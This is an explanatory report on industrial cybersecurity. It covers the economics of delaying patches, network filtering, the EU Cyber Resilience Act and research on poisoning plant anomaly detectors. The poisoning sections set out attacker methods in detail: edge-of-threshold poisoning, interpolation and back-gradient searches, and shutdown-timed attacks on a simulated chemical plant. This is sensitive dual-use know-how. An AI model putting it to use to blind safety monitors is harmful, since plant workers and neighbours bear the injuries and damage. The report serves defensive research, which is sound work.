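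The $4.56 million average is a rough guide. McMillen writes of more than 6,485 breaches, which is hard to reconcile with the 600 organisations that IBM's study covered, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. He also says that 15% of the organisations had an incident that affected OT, and that 23% of those suffered damage to OT systems or equipment. In a sample of 600, that would be about 90 organisations and 21 organisations. He doesn't make clear which of these two groups the average describes. IBM's 2026 study puts the average for the industrial sector at $5.5 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. That figure covers data breaches of every kind, but if the owner used it for L, break-even would fall to 3.6%.

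The chance p is harder to estimate, and it grows with the wait. Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.2% a week. Over ten weeks it is 2%, and over thirty weeks 5.8%, with break-even after about 22 weeks. With the same flaw and the same costs, a plant that stops every quarter should wait, while a plant that has just restarted after its yearly stop should not. The weekly chance also changes over time. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives 24 days as the median time in 2025 from the disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit, which is working attack code that anyone can obtain, so a patch that was safe to postpone in the first week may be urgent by the fifth.

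So far the calculation includes only the owner's losses. NIST notes that the consequences can also include injuries in the surrounding community and environmental damage, and people outside the company may bear much of that harm. Suppose an incident at the waterworks would cost the owner $4.56 million and its customers and neighbours another $3 million. The break-even p falls to 2.6% when both losses are counted. If p is 3%, the owner still saves money by waiting, even though the total expected loss of $226,800 is more than the cost of the stop. Fines, liability and regulation can shift some of the outside loss back to the owner, but an owner who expects to escape them will wait too long.

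A corrupted model also distorts the decision, because the owner may not notice the corruption. Suppose that, besides the 3% chance of an ordinary incident, there is a 2% chance that an intruder uses the flaw to feed false readings into the detector's training data, and that the resulting missed attack eventually costs $4 million. This adds $80,000 to the expected cost of waiting and brings it to $216,800, so the owner should stop now. An owner who judges the risk only from incidents that people have noticed will leave out the $80,000 and wait. IBM's average also leaves out undiscovered incidents, since nobody can report their cost.

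Patching a controller late fixes the weakness but doesn't undo what the detector has already learned from the controller's readings. If the owner waits six months to patch and the detector retrains every month, six training sets may contain readings from a controller that an intruder could have taken over.

### When waiting is the better choice

Owners sometimes delay a patch because installing it carries its own risks. NIST warns that a patch can remove a vulnerability and still "introduce a greater risk from a production or safety perspective", for example when a control application loses some of its functions. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations delay, cites the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Failures like this make customers trust the next patch less. The review adds that attackers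 sometimes break into vendors, whose updates may then be harmful.

To include this risk in the worked example, suppose a hurried patch is 2 percentage points more likely to fail than a fully tested one. If a failure means ten more hours of lost production, the extra risk adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of patching now, and break-even moves from 4.4% to 4.6%. If a failure could wreck $5 million worth of equipment, the extra risk adds $100,000 and break-even rises to 6.6%. The risk of a hurried patch is therefore a strong reason to delay patching a safety controller, but a weak one when a device's failure would only stop a line.

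Most flaws are also never attacked. Huff and colleagues note that manufacturers and researchers disclose more than 40,000 a year, but only about 200 a year are found to be in active use by attackers. Dragos' *Launched*, which announces the company's review of 2025, classes 3% of flaws in industrial products as needing immediate action, 71% as able to wait for the next maintenance stop or for other protective measures, and 27% as not worth fixing. A Dragos press release puts the urgent share at 2%. The company sells help with this kind of sorting, but even if the urgent share is several times higher than it estimates, a plant that stopped for every patch would find most of those stops unnecessary.

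It is hard to know which flaws are urgent. Huff and colleagues studied CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which had nearly 1,400 entries by August 2025. Only two were for software that they classed specifically as industrial control software. A quarter were for operating systems such as Windows and Linux, and browsers, network gateways and firewalls were also common. They estimate that 65% of the entries affect products that could plausibly be found in a plant, but they used a language model to sort the products, and a particular plant may not use a given product.

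This makes the problem somewhat easier for an owner worried about poisoning. The historian, the computer that trains the model and the gateways that forward data tend to run ordinary software of this kind. In the tank example, the controller can keep the pump running while the historian restarts, which leaves a gap of a few minutes in the records. Not every plant works this way, and some gateways also carry commands. But an owner who postpones all patches until the yearly stop may be leaving some machines vulnerable that could be patched while the plant runs.

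### Filtering attacks at the network

An owner who can't patch a device can try to keep attacks from reaching it. NIST calls this kind of substitute a compensating control, and gives the example of a firewall with deep packet inspection. An ordinary firewall controls which computers may exchange messages. Deep packet inspection also examines what the messages contain, including industrial commands.

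Suppose the flaw in the tank's controller lets an attacker take it over with an overlong configuration message. The plant installs a filter on the cable between the controller and the rest of the network. The filter checks the length of the relevant field in each message and discards the message if the field is too long. Tank level reports and ordinary pump commands pass through. Another rule could reject all configuration messages that don't come from the engineer's workstation. Security companies call this virtual patching because it blocks the known attack while the flaw stays in the controller.

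A filter can also change the owner's decision. If p is 6%, the plant in the example should stop now. But if a filter costs $20,000 and halves p to 3%, waiting has an expected cost of $156,800, including the filter, which is less than the $200,000 cost of stopping now. The owner can then install the patch at the next planned stop. Dividing the network into segments is simpler and has a similar effect, because a computer in the office or on another production line then can't reach the controller.

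Manufacturers give owners little help protecting devices without a patch. Huff and colleagues found that only 13% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had a manufacturer's workaround specific enough to use in place of a patch. To fill this gap, they worked out how each attack proceeds and which measure would interrupt it, and produced 252 measures for 198 flaws. The most common was dividing the network. They expect more than half of the techniques to be highly effective, but they didn't test the measures in a plant.

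A filter detects only the attacks that someone has written rules for. It may be unable to read encrypted messages, and it cannot stop an intruder who is already on the controller's side of it or who connects a laptop directly to the controller. Rodda and Mavroudis warn that relying on a protected perimeter creates a single point of failure, because the devices inside are defenceless once an attacker gets through. The filter can also break down. TXOne recommends equipment with a bypass that lets traffic continue when this happens, which keeps the plant running but leaves the controller unprotected until someone repairs the filter.

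Filtering helps against poisoning only at the break-in stage. Once an attacker controls the level sensor, the filter lets its false reports through as it does true ones.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act changes

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products with digital elements, including industrial controllers, gateways and networked sensors. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to the web page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers and start in stages.

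Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers send the reports to a national incident-response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. They must also inform affected users.

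Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. From then on, a manufacturer that sells a new controller in the EU has to handle the controller's vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period. Article 13 of the Act sets this period at five years or more, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer has to consider how long people are expected to use the product, so five years should often be too short for an industrial controller. But the Act doesn't guarantee support for the 20 years or more that a plant may keep one.

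The reporting duties also cover products sold before December 2027 and continue after support ends, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which cites guidance that the Commission published in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow it. The duty to fix flaws, however, lasts only for the support period. An owner would be unwise to count on fixes after that, even though NCSC Ireland describes manufacturers as responsible for a product's "full operational lifecycle".

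The Act therefore gives the owner of a controller that went into service in 2015 earlier warnings but no right to a patch. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, and the duties that start in December 2027 apply to equipment sold before that date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Act also doesn't require plant owners to install available patches. If the maker of the tank's controller reports an exploited flaw but offers no fix, the owner will learn of the danger sooner but will still have to choose between installing a filter, replacing the controller and accepting the risk.

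## Can false sensor readings teach a monitoring model to accept an attack?

In experiments, false sensor readings can teach a monitoring model to accept an attack if the model retrains on live readings and the attacker changes those readings gradually. How long this takes depends heavily on the detector's settings, as a very simple detector shows.

Suppose the detector for the water tank learns only one number, the mean level, and accepts any reading within 5 cm of it. At each retraining it moves the mean a fifth of the way towards the readings it has accepted. An attacker who controls the level sensor keeps its reports exactly 5 cm above the current mean. The detector accepts them, and the next retraining raises the mean by 1 cm. The attacker then raises the reports by 1 cm and does the same after each retraining.

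The planned attack needs a report 40 cm above the original mean, which would raise an alert at the start. After 35 retrainings the mean is 35 cm higher, so the same report is only 5 cm away and the detector accepts it. If the detection threshold is 2.5 cm instead, each retraining moves the mean by only 0.5 cm, and the mean has to rise by 37.5 cm. The attacker then needs 75 retrainings. In a plant that retrains weekly, that is 17 months instead of eight. For a distance d, a threshold τ and a share α by which the mean moves, the general rule is:

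number of retrainings = (d − τ) / (α × τ)

Real, gradual changes in sensor readings can hide this kind of attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes a detector for indoor farms that retrains on recent weeks of data because crops grow and the heating changes with the seasons. An attacker could add small false changes to the real ones until the detector classifies clearly abnormal readings, such as a sudden rise in humidity, as normal.

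### Why a long memory slows the attacker

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mathematically analyzed detectors of this type, which learn an average and accept whatever lies within a fixed radius of it. They proved that the attacker's best choice is a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack, as in the tank example.

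If the detector learns from a fixed number n of recent points, i poisoned points can move the average by i/n radii. The tank detector corresponds to n = 5, so 35 points move its mean by seven radii, or 35 cm. If the detector instead keeps every point, each new one counts for less, and the average moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it by seven radii would then take almost 5,500 poisoned points, or 15 years instead of five weeks at one point a day. But keeping every point also makes the detector adapt too slowly to keep up with concept drift.

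Keeping old data is also risky if some of it is already false. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that some network-security models keep a small store of old examples and reuse them at every update. One corrupted example in the store then affects every later version of the model.

Kloft and Laskov also looked at an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the training data. The honest data keeps pulling the average back, so the expected shift can't exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving the average by one radius takes half the data, and moving it by seven takes seven eighths. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on web traffic, where this limit is a strong protection because honest visitors supply most of the data. It helps much less in a plant, because a captured level sensor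 supplies every reading of that level. A second sensor on the same tank would help only if the attacker couldn't reach it. Kravchik and colleagues doubt that this is usually the case, since neighbouring sensors tend to have the same location, protection and supplier.

After 35 retrainings, the tank detector accepts only levels from 30 to 40 cm above the original mean, so the true normal level now raises an alert. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying the sensor's readings to avoid detection. A neural network learns patterns instead of a single mean, so it might learn to accept both the attack and normal operation.

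### The attacker's problem

Kravchik and colleagues looked for poison that does exactly this to an autoencoder. The attacker starts with a target attack A, for instance a report of low water from a full tank, and searches for a set of poisoned recordings P. With D for the plant's normal training records, V for a separate set of normal records and w for the model's parameters, the problem is:

choose P to minimise E(A, w*)

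where w* minimises the training error on D and P together

subject to g(P, w*) ≤ τ and g(V, w*) ≤ τ

E is the retrained model's error when it reconstructs the attack. As in the first section, the function g is the gap that the detector compares with its threshold τ.

The problem contains one optimisation inside another. The attacker can't set the parameters w* directly, because the plant's own training produces them. To find out how well a set of poisoned readings works, the attacker has to train a copy of the model on them and then test that copy on the attack.

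The condition on P is needed because Kravchik and colleagues assume that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alert, so a poisoned recording that sets off the detector never reaches the training set. The condition on V keeps the detector working normally, since a sudden run of false alarms would lead an engineer to the problem. When the poison did cause false alarms in the experiments, the program added clean records until the alarms stopped.

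The search is harder than it was for the tank detector because an autoencoder reads short, overlapping sequences over time. One false value appears in several sequences and affects the reconstruction of its neighbours. Each poisoned recording, which Kravchik and colleagues call a poisoning sample, therefore has to look plausible from beginning to end. It covers at least one full cycle of the signal, such as the filling and emptying of a tank.

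### Two ways to search for poison

Interpolation is the simpler method. The program starts with a normal recording and a recording of the planned attack, and tests one halfway between them on the detector. If the detector raises an alert, the program tries a smaller step. If not, it adds the recording to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process from that recording. It stops when the detector accepts the attack or the steps become too small to matter. This applies the gradual approach from the tank example to whole recordings.

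Back-gradient optimisation calculates which change to the poison would most reduce the model's error on the attack. The poison affects this error only through the model's parameters, so the method has to calculate how the parameters change with the poison and how the error changes with the parameters. The first is hard to calculate because training takes many small steps and the parameters from each one aren't stored. The method therefore starts with the finished parameters and reverses the training step by step, adding up the poison's influence as it goes. It then changes the poison slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process.

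Each round of back-gradient optimisation took 53 to 84 seconds on a rented server, compared with 28 to 47 seconds for interpolation. The researchers allowed up to 300 rounds, so a single back-gradient search could take about seven hours. They consider both methods too slow to calculate poison during an attack.

The first tests of the two methods used artificial wave-shaped signals. The detector learned to accept false values more easily when they stayed within the signal's normal range. Back-gradient optimisation made it accept changes of up to 90% of that range. When the false values went outside the range, neither method got the detector to accept changes of more than 50%, which was also the limit set by the network's last layer. Many of these attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data.

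### Seven attacks on SWaT's tanks

For a more realistic test, Kravchik and colleagues used recorded data from SWaT. They chose seven of its attacks, all of which falsified a tank's level reading. The attacker controlled one level sensor and knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule. The detector monitored that sensor and two or three related signals, such as the flow into the tank and the state of a pump.

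The researchers tested the poisoning on recorded data, not on the physical plant. The SWaT recording contains the false readings from each attack but not the true levels at the time, and attempts to reconstruct those levels were too inaccurate, so the researchers recreated the attacks by making the same changes to records of normal operation. They scaled each signal so that its normal range had a width of 1. On this scale, the usual detection threshold was 0.2, and the attacks changed the level by between 0.83 and 1.

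Attacks 3 and 16 change the level by only 1 mm a second. At the usual threshold, one or two poisoning samples were enough to hide either attack. The researchers therefore retested both at a threshold of 0.1, and did the same for attack 31. Each pair of figures in the table gives the number of samples needed with interpolation, then with back-gradient optimisation.

| Attack | False report | Threshold | 2 readings per sequence | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
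|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stage 1 level rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 7 | Stage 3 level dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16 | Stage 3 level falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 / 1 | failed / failed | failed / failed | failed / failed |
| 31 | Stage 4 level low | 0.1 | 11 / failed | 31 / failed | 29 / failed | 39 / failed |
| 32 | Stage 3 level dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
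| 33 | Stage 1 level high | 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / failed |
| 36 | Stage 1 level dangerously low | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and back-gradient optimisation in 20. Back-gradient optimisation is the more sophisticated method and had done better on most of the artificial signals. Kravchik and colleagues think interpolation did better here because real sensors are less closely related to each other than the artificial signals were, which favours interpolation's larger steps.

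The difficulty of hiding attack 16 depended heavily on the threshold and the sequence length. At a threshold of 0.2, it was one of the easiest attacks to hide. At 0.1, both methods still succeeded when the detector processed two readings at a time, but neither found working poison within 300 rounds for sequences of 10, 20 or 30 readings.

Each sample is a whole recording, and the experiment retrained the model after every one, so an attack that needs few samples can still take a long time. If a plant retrained weekly and the attacker got one sample into each retraining, attack 7 would take a week against a detector with the shortest sequences, and attack 31 would take 39 weeks against one with sequences of 30. By then the process may have drifted enough to make the poison useless, or an operator may have noticed the poison.

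Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to two more water-distribution datasets, one from a simulated network called BATADAL and one from WADI, a scaled-down physical network. At least one of the two methods succeeded at every sequence length on both datasets. Against WADI's detector, back-gradient optimisation needed between 18 and 135 samples. Interpolation needed no more than three but failed at the longest sequences.

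### Tighter thresholds and longer sequences

A lower threshold is the more convincing defence. When the researchers lowered it for attack 7, the attacker needed more and more samples, until no poison worked. They also found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms anywhere in the SWaT data. Most of the successful attacks were therefore against a detector whose threshold was four times as high as necessary, and a well-adjusted detector would probably have resisted more of them. But the SWaT data covers only eleven days at a test plant, and a factory that changes products or raw materials may get constant false alarms with such a low threshold.

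Longer sequences also helped, usually forcing the attacker to use more poison, as the table shows. For attack 36, however, interpolation needed slightly fewer samples at 30 readings than at 20. The detector's average F1 score on all the SWaT attacks fell by less than 3%, from 0.846 when it processed one reading at a time to 0.824 when it processed 40.

Some evidence also suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the sequence length. In the 2022 tests, Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison for one sequence length and used it against detectors with another. Poison for a shorter sequence also worked on a longer one in 18 of 20 combinations, but successful poison for a longer sequence worked on a shorter one in only 3 of 16. These tests used artificial signals and put all the poison into the training set at once. In a running plant, the detector would check each sample first and might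 reject some.

The researchers also tried running a short-sequence detector and a long-sequence detector together, counting an alert from either. On artificial signals, they used interpolation to hide a change of half the normal range. The attacker needed eight samples against the short-sequence detector alone, five against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together. For a slightly smaller attack, the figures were five, three and 12. The long-sequence detector was easier to poison than the short-sequence one in this test, so the benefit must have come from combining them. The plant would have to handle false alarms from both.

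All of these measures slow the attacker, but each detector still adapts to whatever data it accepts. A fixed reference model would avoid this problem but would become outdated as the process drifts.

### When the attacker doesn't know the detector

These studies assume that the attacker knows the detector completely. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that states are often behind attacks on industrial plants and have the resources to gather the information. The assumption is reasonable for a worst case, but an outsider who has captured a single sensor would usually know much less.

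The 2022 study tested what happens when part of this knowledge is wrong. The attacker prepared poison on a model trained with plain gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, but the target detectors were trained with two common variants, Momentum and Adam. According to the paper's text, the poison worked in 32 of 60 settings with gradient descent, and of those 32, it also worked in 13 with Momentum (about 40%) and nine with Adam (about 28%).

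The paper's detailed results don't match these totals. They list 30 settings and 16 successes, and in those 16 the poison carried over to Momentum 13 times and to Adam nine times. Those counts give rates of 81% and 56%, twice those in the text. If the detailed list is right, a plant is only slightly safer when the attacker doesn't know the training procedure.

A different type of network gave much better protection. The attacker prepared poison for an autoencoder, while the plant used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole sequence of readings. The poison failed in all 70 settings. The convolutional detector's gap on the attack shrank by about as much as the autoencoder's, but stayed above the threshold. The researchers tested only one convolutional design, so the result may reflect that design more than convolutional networks in general. An attacker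 who suspected a different type of network could also prepare more poison than the autoencoder required.

### A chemical plant that reacts to the poison

The attacker's false readings go to the controller as well as the monitoring model, and recorded data doesn't capture how the controller responds. If a false reading puts the level slightly too high, the controller may close a valve, which changes the flow, the true level and everything downstream. Adding false readings to SWaT's recordings doesn't change the recorded valve positions.

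Kravchik and colleagues therefore turned to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor, and a stripper that cleans the final product. The simulation provides 41 measurements and 12 control settings, and 20 controllers keep the process stable. If a pressure, temperature or level passes a safety limit, the plant shuts down automatically.

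The simulated attacks were meant to cause a shutdown in a part of the plant away from the falsified sensor and after the false readings had ended. The researchers had to design these attacks themselves. The controllers corrected small disturbances, but large ones caused an immediate and obvious shutdown.

In one of the four attacks, the sensor that measures liquid flow out of the separator reads too high for almost three hours, so a controller closes the valve. Liquid collects in the separator, and its rising level gradually makes the controllers open the valve again, until the process settles. When the false readings stop, the reported flow suddenly drops. The valve opens wide, a surge of liquid runs into the stripper, and the stripper's level passes its safety limit.

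Timing was one of two reasons this plant was harder to poison. The researchers tried the same false readings at 15 starting times over seven and a half hours, and the readings caused a shutdown at only some of those times. After four poisoning samples, shutdowns became more frequent, and smaller attacks were enough to cause them. Poisoning could therefore shut the plant down before the detector had learned to accept the attack, which would expose the attacker and stop the supply of training data.

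The other difficulty was that the detector also monitored signals the attacker didn't control. Each poisoned reading made the controllers move valves, which changed these signals abruptly. In the SWaT experiments the attacker could mix a normal recording with an attack recording, but such a mixture didn't match how the simulated plant behaved, so the detector raised an alert.

The researchers dealt with this by training two more models for the attacker. A neural network predicted how the other signals would respond to each poisoned sample, and a second model predicted whether the plant would shut down. The attacker gave the process time to recover after each sample, added poison only when a shutdown seemed unlikely, and started the attack only when a shutdown seemed very likely.

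With this help, all four attacks succeeded after four to 11 poisoning samples. The detector had raised 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts for the attacks without poisoning. After poisoning, it raised none for three of them and 71 for the separator attack, all immediately before the shutdown and too late to be useful. The researchers used only interpolation here because the results of back-gradient optimisation were too erratic on this process.

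The result shows that poisoning can work even when the process reacts, but the attack required an unusually well-equipped attacker. To train the shutdown model, the researchers collected between 518 and 19,537 cases for each attack from the simulator. An attacker can't practise like that on a real plant without someone noticing, and an accurate simulator of someone else's plant is hard to get. The detector was also limited to three or four of the 53 signals. The researchers tested their defences on SWaT data and artificial signals but not on the chemical plant, so it is unclear how well they work when the controllers respond.

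### Why an earlier study found more resistance

A year before the SWaT results above, two members of the same group, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog*. They used the same two search methods and the same kind of autoencoder on ten SWaT attacks. They reported that the detector resisted all ten and that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

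The researchers' tests on artificial signals had suggested that the attacks were too large to hide, so they reduced the attacks before searching for poison. Even at a quarter of the normal range, poison couldn't hide six of the ten attacks. The other four succeeded at between 0.35 and 0.55. One of these, attack 31, needed no poison because the reduced attack was already below the threshold.

After Kravchik and Shabtai changed the detector, the search failed in all four cases where it had succeeded, even at the smallest size they tried. They added two related signals for attacks 16, 33 and 36, and lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 for attack 31.

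These findings are hard to reconcile with the 2021 study. For attack 33, the 2020 and 2021 detectors both monitored the tank's level, the flow into it, the inlet valve and the pump, with the same threshold and a sequence length of two readings. No poison worked against the 2020 detector, but against the 2021 detector interpolation needed two samples and back-gradient optimisation needed one. Neither of the later papers cites the 2020 paper, so neither explains the difference.

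The most likely reason is that the researchers built the attacks differently in the two studies. In 2020 they used the false readings from the SWaT recording, some of which were far outside anything the detector had seen. In attack 32, for example, the false level reached 1.8 on a scale where normal levels ran from 0 to 1. In 2021 they recreated the attacks from normal records, with changes no larger than the normal range. In both studies' artificial tests, it was harder to teach the detector to accept values beyond the normal range. The 2020 study also kept only one reading every five seconds and had no true levels to start its search from. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

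The 2020 results are therefore poor evidence that autoencoders resist poisoning in general, but they suggest that monitoring several related signals helps. The attacker controls only one of them, and the others limit which false readings are believable. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, federated learning. In its tests on industrial data, including SWaT and WADI, forcing the attacker's poison to obey the physical relations between the sensors removed a substantial share of the damage, but the model could still learn to accept the attack.

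The disagreement between the studies is also smaller than their headlines suggest. In both later papers, Kravchik and colleagues still say the detectors have some inherent robustness, because most attacks needed a long series of poisoning samples.

### What newer research adds

No one seems to have independently replicated the three studies. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says that researchers have studied the poisoning of plant detectors much less than evasion, and cites the 2021 and 2022 papers as the work on detectors that retrain during operation. Its own experiments concern attack records in the stored data that engineers use to build the initial model. The evidence on poisoning through live readings therefore comes mainly from one group, which has mostly tested one type of network.

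Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (October 2026) examine a related danger in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*. In their scenario, engineers collect readings from a plant to design a new controller. An attacker falsifies those readings but stops before the controller goes into service.

The engineers check the data before they use it. They know roughly how the plant can behave, which leaves a range of possible models. They find the model in this range that best predicts the readings. Its remaining error, relative to the plant's normal noise, is an anomaly score. If the score is too high, they reject the data.

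Tsuboi and colleagues worked out which changes to the readings leave this score the same, whatever the data. Within the broad class of changes they considered, the attacker has to apply one fixed transformation, similar to a rotation, to all the readings. It must preserve the apparent size of the noise and turn every model the engineers consider possible into another they consider possible. The falsified readings then fit a believable plant that isn't the real one, and the engineers design a controller for it.

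In a numerical example, the researchers measured the damage with the spectral radius, a number that is below 1 if disturbances die out once the controller is running and above 1 if they grow. Their attack raised it to 2.67 while the anomaly score stayed practically zero. An earlier method that changed the data by a similar amount raised it to only 1.23 and pushed the anomaly score above 22,000, which would be much easier to detect.

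This result shows the limits of checking whether readings agree with each other, since an attacker who changes all of them together can keep them consistent. The attacker must also know the plant's true behaviour and control the channel that carries the measurements. An attacker could get that control by capturing a gateway, but not by capturing a single level sensor. The result doesn't confirm the results on autoencoders, because the system is a simple linear one and the target is a controller instead of a detector.

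## What happens when attack records enter the stored training data?

An anomaly detector can learn to accept an attack as normal from its first training set, without gradual poisoning through retraining. This happens when an engineer exports past readings from the historian as examples of normal operation and some of them come from an attack. No earlier detector exists at that stage to reject the attack readings.

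### How attack records pass for normal ones

The simplest reason attack records end up in the training data is that nobody labeled them as attacks. Suppose an intruder made a tank's level sensor report false values for 20 minutes in March, and nobody noticed. The incident log has no entry, so an engineer who exports the spring's readings in June has no reason to leave those 20 minutes out.

Even if plant staff know about an attack, a misaligned time window can leave part of it in the data. For example, the log may show an attack from 14:00 to 14:20, but the historian's clock is ten minutes fast, so its records of the attack are stamped 14:10 to 14:30. If an engineer deletes the records stamped 14:00 to 14:20, the last ten minutes of the attack remain in the data.

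Deleted records can return if someone carelessly merges exports, for instance by combining the cleaned March file with an older copy. An intruder can also alter the historian itself, by changing stored values or removing the mark from a known attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a study from Ontario Tech University in Canada, lists all four problems as ways training data can go wrong.

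An outsider who controls only a device can cause the missing label by running an attack that nobody notices. If the device is a gateway that timestamps its readings, the outsider could also misalign the window by shifting the gateway's clock. A careless merger is the plant's own mistake. Altering the historian requires deeper access. In SWaT, the historian is one network level above the sensors, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework for Multimodal Data in Industrial Control Systems*.

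In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of 50 studies, Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) point out that the poisoning results assume an attacker who can already put samples into the training pipeline. They add that researchers have barely explored how false live readings end up in training data.

### Eleven detectors, three kinds of contamination

The Ontario Tech researchers trained 11 anomaly detectors on SWaT data and contaminated the training set in three ways. In random injection, they added randomly chosen SWaT attack records to the normal ones. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal reading. In feature-noise injection, they slightly changed the values in some normal records without adding any.

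The researchers added or changed a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which control chance elements such as the choice of records. After each training run, they set the detection threshold on separate, uncontaminated records and measured the detector's performance on a third set.

The table gives each detector's results without contamination and its largest fall in F1 across the 12 combinations of method and amount. The false-negative rate here is mostly the share of attack readings that the detector missed, not the share of whole attacks.

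| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detection | Angles to its nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated it is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
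| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to one of eight clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre that ignores extremes | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around most of the data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fit to the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
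| Histogram-based score | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Random injection did the most damage, much of it already at 1%. F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder, from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for k-nearest neighbours and from 0.874 to 0.305 for angle-based detection. The plain autoencoder's F1 declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%.

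An alarm that never stopped would score 0.217 on this data, because about 12% of the readings belong to attacks. The three detectors that rely on neighbours scored between 0.200 and 0.216 at their worst, so they were no more useful than that alarm.

The scores of PCA and the one-class SVM barely fell, but both had missed more attack readings to begin with. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42% of the attack readings even with clean training data. The choice of detector depends on how far the engineer trusts the data. The local outlier factor beats PCA by 0.063 on clean data, but its score falls by 0.478 at 1% random injection, while PCA's never falls by more than 0.045. On average, PCA scores higher if the chance of such contamination is above about 15%.

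Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at low levels, but the three neighbour-based detectors failed badly as the amount grew. Feature noise had little effect on any detector. The experiments used only one strength of noise, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each signal. If a tank level normally varies by about 4 cm, a typical change would be 0.6 cm. An attacker who altered the historian would probably shift the values further, and all in the same direction.

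### Why neighbours matter so much

An invented example shows why the neighbour-based detectors fail first. The training set contains 1,000 tank levels between 55 and 65 cm, with a mean of 60 cm, and an attacker plans to report a level of 90 cm. A k-nearest neighbours detector raises an alert because the fifth-nearest training reading is at least 25 cm away.

Now five attack readings between 89 and 91 cm enter the training set. The fifth-nearest reading is then at most 1 cm away, so the detector accepts the attack. The other 1,000 readings make no difference, because the detector uses only the five nearest. The five readings would have little effect on a detector that measured distance from the mean, since they raise the mean by only 0.15 cm.

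PCA and the histogram-based score also summarise all the data, so a few attack records change them little. The isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 records, and at 1% contamination two or three of those would be attack records.

For detectors trained on the full dataset, 1% was about 2,770 one-second readings. That is 46 minutes out of 77 hours, or roughly the length of two average SWaT attacks. The neighbour-based detectors used a sample of 50,000 readings to save computing time, so about 500 attack readings were enough to ruin them.

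The researchers planted scattered seconds from the whole range of attacks, whereas two missed attacks in a real plant would probably leave two continuous stretches of records. They also divided most of the data at random, so neighbouring seconds of one attack could end up in both the training and the test set. With 500 planted readings, there is about one for every 110 seconds of attack. When the detector classified a test reading, it had often already learned an almost identical one as normal. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how badly neighbour-based detectors would handle an attack they had never seen.

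The LSTM autoencoder's result needs similar caution. The researchers tested the model on the second half of the attack recording but took the planted records from the whole recording, so some planted readings almost certainly appear in the test data too. However, 1% random injection halved the model's score even though they had chosen its settings partly for good performance under similarity-targeted injection.

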